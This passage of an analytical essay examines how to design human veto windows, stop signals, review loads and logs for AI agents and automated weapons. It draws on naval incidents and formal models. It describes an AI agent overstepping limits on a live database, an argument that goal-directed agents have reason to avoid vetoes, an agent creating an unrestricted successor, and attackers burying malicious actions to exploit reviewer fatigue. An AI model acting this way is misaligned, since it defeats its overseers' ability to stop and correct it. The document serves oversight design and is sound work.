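More time helps only if someone uses it to check. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report an analyst had produced with AI. Aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating also cites reporting that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system that was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses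 told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions.

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the National Defense University, draw a different conclusion from the same weakness. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that an approval or veto at the end comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They want engineers to first translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape everything the system does.

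Their model treats the system's behavior as a mixture of slow and fast components, like the frequencies in a sound. The slow ones carry lasting aims and policy limits, and the fast ones carry reactions to events. A weighting function strengthens or dampens each component according to the mission and the acceptable risk. The model remains a proposal. The article reports no trial of it and doesn't explain how a commander would check that the weights match their intent.

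Admiral Less's experience supports the diagnosis, because his subordinates had already decided the aircraft was an F-14 before they asked him. The Tornado shows the danger in the proposed solution, because it was classified as a missile under overly broad criteria written long before the war. Aegis doctrine statements already build in intent early in a modest way, and operators have trouble predicting how the statements interact.

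A few months earlier, in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) had defended a live role for people. They wrote that part of a human commander's value is the ability to change the pace of decisions. The Chinese ship is a good example, since those preparing to board it could still turn back. Constraints written in advance can't replace that ability unless one of them specifies when the system should slow down and ask.

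Burak Oktenli offers such a rule in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli argues that a system that finishes an action before anyone can intervene has acted without authority, and that the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision." Oktenli proposes a check outside the AI model that pauses before high-stakes actions and aborts them if authorization doesn't arrive. The system could take low-stakes, reversible actions by itself, such as collecting more sensor data. The incident with Summer Yue's inbox supports putting the check outside the model, since her agent apparently lost an instruction that existed only in its conversation. Oktenli also warns that checking single steps can miss harm that comes from the whole sequence, as the harm from Knight's orders did.

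Aborting by default suits an attack that can wait, such as Oktenli's example of a drone about to strike near protected civilian buildings. It would be disastrous for a ship under missile attack, such as the Gravely, because the harm from doing nothing is also irreversible. The threshold test separates the two cases by the size of B, which is close to zero for many planned strikes and very large for the Gravely.

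### Control through the decision to switch on

Defenders of automatic air defense argue that people control these systems even though nobody approves each shot. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system, and watch it so that they can turn it off if conditions change. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had demanded full awareness of the target area and a way to call off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that even a thrown rock cannot be recalled, and that commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target since the catapult.

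Several legal and military writers take a similar view. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that autonomous weapons can be lawful in many situations if people still decide when and how to use them. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued for judging human control across the whole targeting process. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* adds that requiring a human action for each attack could remove much of the benefit of autonomy.

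This position still sets strict conditions. Horowitz and Scharre argue that someone who presses a firing button whenever a light comes on does not meaningfully control the weapon. They require informed, conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper design, testing and training. The director near Karbala did not meet the first requirement, because an order to ready the launchers isn't an informed decision to fire them, and the Army's "rote drills" fell short of the training requirement. By the defenders' own standard, the Patriot batteries were not under meaningful human control in 2003, even though officers had chosen where to put them and when to turn them on.

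The decision to switch a system on can stand in for approval of each shot only while the surroundings stay as the commander expected. If a captain puts Phalanx in automatic in empty water with missiles coming, almost anything that meets its criteria will be a threat, so the captain has in effect approved every shot. In the usual account of the Jarrett, the crew made the same decision near a friendly battleship that was launching decoys, where they could be much less sure that the system would fire only at threats. A commander who can't keep friendly or civilian traffic out of the area needs someone supervising each shot more closely, with enough time to check it. If there isn't enough time, the commander can only decide whether to switch the system on at all.

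Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed putting such distinctions into law as if-then rules. The mission, the place and the way the weapon works would determine how much human control each use requires. These rules fit the cases better than a single standard for all weapons. They would permit the Gravely's gun in open water and require much more human control over a Patriot battery beneath a busy flight path, though someone would still have to decide when an area had become too crowded.

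### Who answers for a wrong action

Horowitz and Scharre call it an accountability gap when a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody is responsible, and they cite the Patriot shootdowns as an example. But the gap doesn't depend on automation. People made every decision in the shootdown of Flight 655, and nobody received lasting punishment.

Holding the last person in the chain responsible is simple but often unfair, and Hawley thought it was unfair to the tactical director near Karbala. A supervisor should be held responsible for failing to use a veto only if the window was long enough and the information good enough for a competent person to have used it. By that standard, the Gettysburg's superiors, who stayed silent for almost five minutes, are more responsible than the director.

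Annett and Giordano argue that responsibility extends to whoever designs and configures the system. In the Tornado case, that would include the people who left the missile criteria too broad and those who trained crews to trust the software. Spreading responsibility among so many people can leave each with very little of it. Horowitz and Scharre answer that an identifiable person should decide to use the weapon, while others remain accountable for their own part.

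Financial regulation already does something like this. The SEC's rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply with it. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a statement without noticing that it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Eight senior employees had signed similar wording. After the loss, Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order, which named the company but not the chief executive (SEC, 2013).

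Signing an authorization can become as automatic as clicking through a permission prompt. One of the SEC's enforcement chiefs said brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Whoever authorizes a machine to act without waiting for approval should have to answer both questions in writing before switching it on, and estimate how often the trigger is likely to be wrong where the machine will operate. Investigators could then compare the estimate with what happened, and would know who made it.

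## How to design a veto window

A designer who lets an agent act under a veto must choose how long the veto window lasts. A longer window gives the supervisor more time to stop a mistake but delays every correct action. The model below weighs the harm from missed mistakes against the harm from delay, measuring both in dollars. It is only an illustration with invented inputs, but it shows which inputs matter most.

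### A simple model

Suppose an AI agent announces an action and waits τ seconds before carrying it out. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and L the harm it would do. Let d be the chance that a supervisor who responds recognizes the error, and F(t) the share of supervisors who respond within t seconds. The notice takes time to arrive and a stop order takes time to work, and ℓ is the total of those delays. Each second of delay to a correct action costs k. The expected loss per action is

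pL[1 − dF(τ − ℓ)] + (1 − p)kτ

The first term is the harm from wrong actions that nobody stops, and the second is the harm from delaying correct ones.

In this example, p = 0.02, L = $10,000, d = 0.6, ℓ = 5 s and k = $0.50. Response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 seconds, so F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/30). About 63 percent of supervisors respond within 30 seconds, and about 5 percent take longer than 90. With no window, the expected loss is 0.02 × $10,000, or $200.

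The window should grow until another second of waiting costs as much as the mistakes it would prevent. That happens at

τ = ℓ + m ln[pLd / (m(1 − p)k)]

where m is the average response time. Here the best window is 5 + 30 ln(120/14.7), or about 68 seconds. Some 88 percent of supervisors respond in time, and the expected loss falls to about $128, of which $95 comes from mistakes and $33 from delay.

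| Change to the inputs | Best window | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 s | $128 |
| Delay costs 1 cent a second | 185 s | $82 |
| Notice and stop signals take 35 s | 98 s | $143 |
| Responses average 15 s | 47 s | $110 |
| Responses average 5 minutes | No window | $200 |
| Supervisor recognizes 90% of errors | 80 s | $74 |
| Supervisor recognizes 10% of errors | No window | $200 |

When the supervisor recognizes only 10 percent of errors, the best window longer than zero is about 14 seconds. It costs about $202, slightly more than having no window, because it delays every correct action and stops very few wrong ones. With these inputs, a window pays for itself only if the supervisor recognizes at least one error in eight. The testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, just above that threshold, and the best window for them would save about $1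 per action. Raising the share of errors the supervisor recognizes (d) from 60 to 90 percent saves about three times as much as halving the response time.

Very short windows stop few errors. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) surveys 19 response windows in existing software and devices. Brief on-screen notices typically last 1 to 10 seconds, while approval requests sent to a phone allow 10 seconds or more. In the example, a 10-second window leaves 5 seconds to respond, and only 15 percent of supervisors would respond in that time. This figure still overstates the window's value, because the model keeps d fixed, and someone with 5 seconds will probably recognize fewer errors than someone with a minute.

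The model also leaves out wrongful vetoes. If a supervisor who responds vetoes a fraction f of correct actions, and each wrongful veto costs V, the expected loss rises by (1 − p)fVF(τ − ℓ). Even a small f matters in the example, because correct actions outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. If f is 5 percent and V is $2,000, wrongful vetoes cancel so much of the benefit that no window is worth having.

A button that lets the supervisor release a correct action early would reduce the delay and, with the 68-second window, lower the expected loss from $128 to about $110. With the button, a longer window always lowers the expected loss in this model. Waiting indefinitely for an answer brings it down to about $97, but the agent then needs the supervisor's approval to act, so the window no longer works as a veto.

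Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, proved a more general version of this result. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the person is equally likely to answer at any moment, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should never take it back. In practice, someone who hasn't answered for ten minutes has probably left the room, so the agent needs a rule for what to do next.

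### When notices arrive faster than anyone can read them

The model treats each action separately, but a supervisor may have many to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs cannot exceed the reviewer's available time. A supervisor who receives 90 notices an hour and needs 60 seconds to check each has 90 minutes of work per hour. At least a third of the notices will lapse unread, unless the supervisor cuts each check to 40 seconds and misses more errors. Under a veto, every unread action goes ahead. If a third of the notices in the earlier example lapsed at random, even the best window would leave an expected loss of about $162.

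Trouble starts well before the supervisor is fully occupied, because notices don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, the average time a notice waits before the supervisor starts on it is

W = ρS / [2(1 − ρ)]

where S is the time per check and ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that the checks take up. At 30 notices an hour, W is 30 seconds. At 45 it is 90 seconds, longer than the whole 68-second window, although the supervisor is free a quarter of the time. At 54 it is four and a half minutes. Someone whose average workload looks comfortable on paper may therefore miss many of the deadlines.

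*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The limit is useful only if exceeding it triggers a response. For example, an agent could wait to start new work so that the reviewer can catch up.

Sending the supervisor fewer notices may also improve the remaining checks. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20 percent. The test set contained 125 actions by a coding agent, mostly hard cases. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, compared with 42 percent when a filter passed on only the riskiest 64 percent of actions. Turan acknowledges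 that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The simulation does show that asking for more reviews can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way.

An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious filter sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, and 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. With a filter that sent 26 percent, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to have any success.

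A supervisor should receive alerts mainly about unusual or consequential actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent ask when an action is irreversible, expensive, new in the context or likely to affect other people, or when it is unsure what the user wants. Knight Capital's 97 ignored emails are an extreme example of unselective alerting.

Someone still has to decide which actions count as risky. Turan had a language model classify the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It classified 87 as safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious one. A designer who sets the filter makes many of the supervisor's decisions in advance, and should test the filter on actions it would let through without an alert.

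### What silence should mean

In naval practice, silence after a UNODIR message means that the subordinate should proceed. Many software systems treat it the other way:

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| UNODIR message | The action goes ahead at the stated time |
| GitHub wait timer | The job goes ahead after the delay |
| Claude permission request | The agent waits |
| GitHub required review | The job fails after 30 days |
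| OpenClaw command approval | The timeout counts as a denial |

GitHub, a service for storing and releasing software, has a wait timer that can delay a job by one minute to 30 days, according to its *Deployments and environments*. The timer works as a veto window if it is used alone and someone can cancel the job during the wait. If a team requires a reviewer's approval instead, an unanswered job fails after 30 days, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building on Claude, says that a permission request can stay pending indefinitely while the agent pauses. In OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a timeout counts as a denial, and OpenClaw's example settings also deny a command when the program can't reach anyone to ask.

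Holding or canceling is a good default for most of what these agents do, because a late software release rarely hurts anyone. It would be a bad default for a ship under missile attack. For some work, neither holding back nor going ahead is a safe default. A group at the University of Southern California discovered this when it gave each of its researchers a software assistant called Friday.

Scerri and colleagues describe how Friday had to tell other people whether its user would attend a meeting. At first, if Friday had learned to leave the decision to the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The developers then had Friday decide for itself after five minutes without an answer. One researcher's Friday reached this limit and wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting. Users took five minutes on average to respond at their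 workstations but an hour on a handheld device, so the limit was far too short for anyone away from a desk.

The eventual solution let Friday gain time with a small, reversible step, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, but required it to plan the whole sequence of steps in advance. Under the earlier rules, one Friday had postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because each delay seemed minor by itself. A coding agent could take similar steps, such as finishing its tests or preparing a backup, while it waits for permission to change a live database.

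A held action can also become out of date. The system described in *Right to History* (2026) repeats its permission checks when a held action is approved, in case the agent's authority has changed since it asked. If no one answers before the time limit, the system treats the action as rejected.

Designers should also check that the default works when the software fails. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reports that the company's control software denied or deferred an action in all 200 trials involving a timeout or an emergency stop. This is good evidence that the software applied its default on the one computer tested. Whether denial was the right default depends on what the agent was doing.

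### Information that doesn't come from the agent

Admiral Less had time to stop the Vincennes, but nearly everything he knew about the aircraft came from the ship itself. A user who reads an agent's own description of its next action has the same problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current systems display the agent's activity in the agent's terms, which makes it hard for users to keep up.

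*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for agents that use a web browser. Before a consequential step, ordinary software reads the pending action from the page's underlying structure and shows it to the user on a card. Routine steps need no confirmation, and a consequential step that the user clearly asked for needs only one tap. Because no language model writes the description, an agent that mistakes a payment button for a search button can't pass that mistake on to the user. The user must still know which payments are legitimate, so for a large payment the card could appear beside the original invoice.

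The warning also has to come before the consequence, and Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message is too late. Designers can often separate the steps a user can undo from the one they can't, and put the veto window just before the latter. An email agent can write drafts and ask before sending them, or move messages to the trash and wait a month before deleting them permanently.

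Splitting an action into steps also limits the harm one missed veto can do. If the El Paso's Phalanx gun had needed new permission to fire again after hitting the drone, the crew would not have had to stop a second burst that was already starting.

### A stop signal that doesn't need the agent's cooperation

A stop signal that goes through the agent itself can fail, as Summer Yue's messages showed. The signal should act on something the agent can't control, such as its access to the model, its passwords or its network connection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving overseers the authority to stop an agent, pause its work, revoke its access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken full effect.

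Designers also have a theoretical reason not to rely on the agent's cooperation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal expects to achieve less of it the more readily people use their veto, which gives the agent a reason to avoid vetoes whatever its goal is. The argument assumes that the agent sees nothing to learn from being overruled. An agent that thought a veto might correct a misunderstanding could welcome one. A designer who can't tell which kind of agent they have should build the stop signal for the less cooperative kind.

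The speed of the signal also matters. With a 35-second delay, like that of OpenAI's Control Room, the best window in the example is half a minute longer and the expected loss rises by about $15 per action. People can add much more delay than the equipment, as Knight's staff did when they tried to repair the router while it was trading. The condition for stopping should therefore be written down, along with the name of someone who may stop the system without asking anyone else.

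### Who holds the veto

Both the admiral and the battle watch captain could have ordered the Gettysburg to stop, but neither did. When several people share a veto, each may assume that another is watching. It is safer to make one person responsible for the veto in each period and name a substitute who takes over if that person doesn't acknowledge a notice within a set time. The handover should cover current tasks and any faulty equipment, such as the Gettysburg's IFF set.

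Any one of the named people should be able to veto an action, and at least one of them should have had no part in planning it. Both ideas are adapted from GitHub's approval rules, which let any one of the named reviewers approve a job, so a single absence doesn't block it, and let a team bar people from approving jobs they started themselves.

Supervisors also need practice at saying no, which the Patriot crews did not get from their rote drills. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing supervisors on cases with constructed errors, where the correct answers are known. It also suggests having reviewers judge real past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their judgments with what supervisors catch under a normal workload. Reserving some decisions for people would help them maintain their skills.

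Such drills can supply measured values for the model. Unannounced test notices measure how quickly people respond, timed stop orders measure ℓ, and planted errors measure d. A small drill gives only a rough estimate. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent.

### Logs that the agent doesn't write

Software agents need a record like the Vincennes's computer tapes, which the crew did not write. *Right to History* describes a design in which the core software that carries out actions also records each request to hold an action and each human response. Fatmi describes a log in which every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an entry later breaks the chain of fingerprints.

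A veto log should record what the notice displayed, when it appeared, who held the veto, what that person did and when any stop order took effect. A log of the agent's commands alone would not show whether the supervisor had a fair chance to intervene. Even the Vincennes's tapes left out what Captain Rogers had on his screen. The log should also include successful vetoes, because without them a company would know how often supervisors had failed but not how often they had prevented harm. The public record on Phalanx has this gap.

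### Formal models of when to act or ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a mathematical game to study when an agent should act alone and when it should ask a person. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent then chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask," while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" the agent or "oversee" it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
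|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can't stop an agent that plays, so this is not a veto in the naval sense. Overman and Bayati left out a forced override so they could study what would lead an agent to defer by choice.

The paper's main theorem says that if the agent gains by playing where it would have asked, the human can't lose from the change. It depends on two assumptions. The first is that the game has a "potential," a quantity that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The human's payoff is the potential plus a remainder, and the second assumption, called "ask-burden," is that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. If the agent gains by playing, the potential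 rises and the remainder doesn't fall, so the human's payoff can't fall either.

The result depends mostly on its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same payoff, which makes it unsurprising that what helps one helps the other. The ask-burden assumption is also doubtful for real supervisors, who may stay alert and skilled partly because agents keep asking them things.

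Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker guarantee for players whose payoffs differ. If each player's payoff departs from a shared one by up to κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight that the players give to each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 40. In one of their experiments the penalty for an unsafe action is 50, so even with a small difference in payoffs, the guarantee permits a loss almost as large as that penalty.

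In that experiment, the agent learned to navigate a simple grid before the researchers added lava. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1. For a single step, doing both is therefore worthwhile if it removes a risk of more than 0.2/50, or 0.4 percent. Unsafe moves fell from about 15 percent to zero, even though the simulated human knew only which moves avoided the lava and picked one of those at random.

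Another experiment used 144 scenarios in which an agent worked with email, payments and similar tools. After training, the agent asked its supervisor at 99.4 percent of risky points and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The supervisor was a language model playing the human, and the two models trained together for the same reward. The result shows that an agent can learn to ask selectively when its supervisor is reliable and always present, but few people who supervise agents at work meet either condition.

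*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings and can't undo its worst mistakes. Without help, it can't tell whether an action it hasn't tried will lead to lasting success or lasting disaster. The agent therefore asks a mentor whenever a situation is too unlike those it has already seen. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero over time, and that it asks less and less often.

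The proof assumes that the mentor answers before the agent acts, so it applies to approval and doesn't help in choosing a deadline. It also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Deleting a test file and deleting a customer database may look alike to an agent, and the guarantee depends on a similarity measure that separates them. The upper bound on the total shortfall grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, a million steps reduce the bound on the average shortfall per step by only about half, ignoring constants.

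*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor as soon as a specified kind of catastrophe first occurs. The mentor can then shut it down. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly. The paper acknowledges that the agent might create a successor without the same restriction. A mentor who stopped the original might be unable to stop the successor.

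Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, come closer to everyday work by having several agents share one person who is available only some of the time. Each agent lacks a piece of information. It can search old records for the answer, get on with other parts of the task, or ask. If r is the chance that the records contain the answer and a is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

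ra(1 − a)^k / [1 − r + r(1 − a)^k]

With r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, that chance is 30 percent for the first search and falls to 21, 14 and 8 percent for the next three. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, which saves the person some time.

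Wang and colleagues prove that ranking each agent's question separately can't always produce the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its average loss was within 0.07 percent of the minimum possible, and 18 to 31 percent below that of three common rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that an unanswered question only causes delay. Under a veto, an unanswered notice lets the action go ahead, so a supervisor should also give priority to notices that are about to expire and whose actions would do the most harm.

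### When no useful window fits

Sometimes a window long enough for a person to respond is too long for the task. This is true for a crew with seven seconds to judge a fast missile and for a programmer whose agent runs a command in a tenth of a second. In the model, it happens when responses average five minutes and each minute of delay costs $30.

One remedy is to set tighter limits in advance. If a spending cap or restricted access limited the harm the agent in the example could do to $1,000, the expected loss with no window would be $20. That is far below the $128 expected with the best window and no such limit, and a window would no longer be worth its cost. The limit would also block some useful actions, which the agent would have to refer to a person.

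Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an agent that must handle each alert from a telephone network within five minutes. It may fix minor problems by itself but must pass major ones to a person. They also recommend nesting limits, starting with an isolated workspace and adding restrictions on files, network access, request rates and total spending. If one limit fails, the next still contains the damage. Rate and spending limits are particularly useful against harm from repeated actions like Knight's.

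If no limit can reduce the possible harm to an acceptable level, the agent should not have the authority. For Replit's agent, that would have meant no access to the live database during the freeze, and Lemkin would have lost almost nothing. A captain facing a missile attack risks much more by refusing to delegate, and has to decide beforehand whether the area is clear enough of friendly aircraft to put the gun in automatic.
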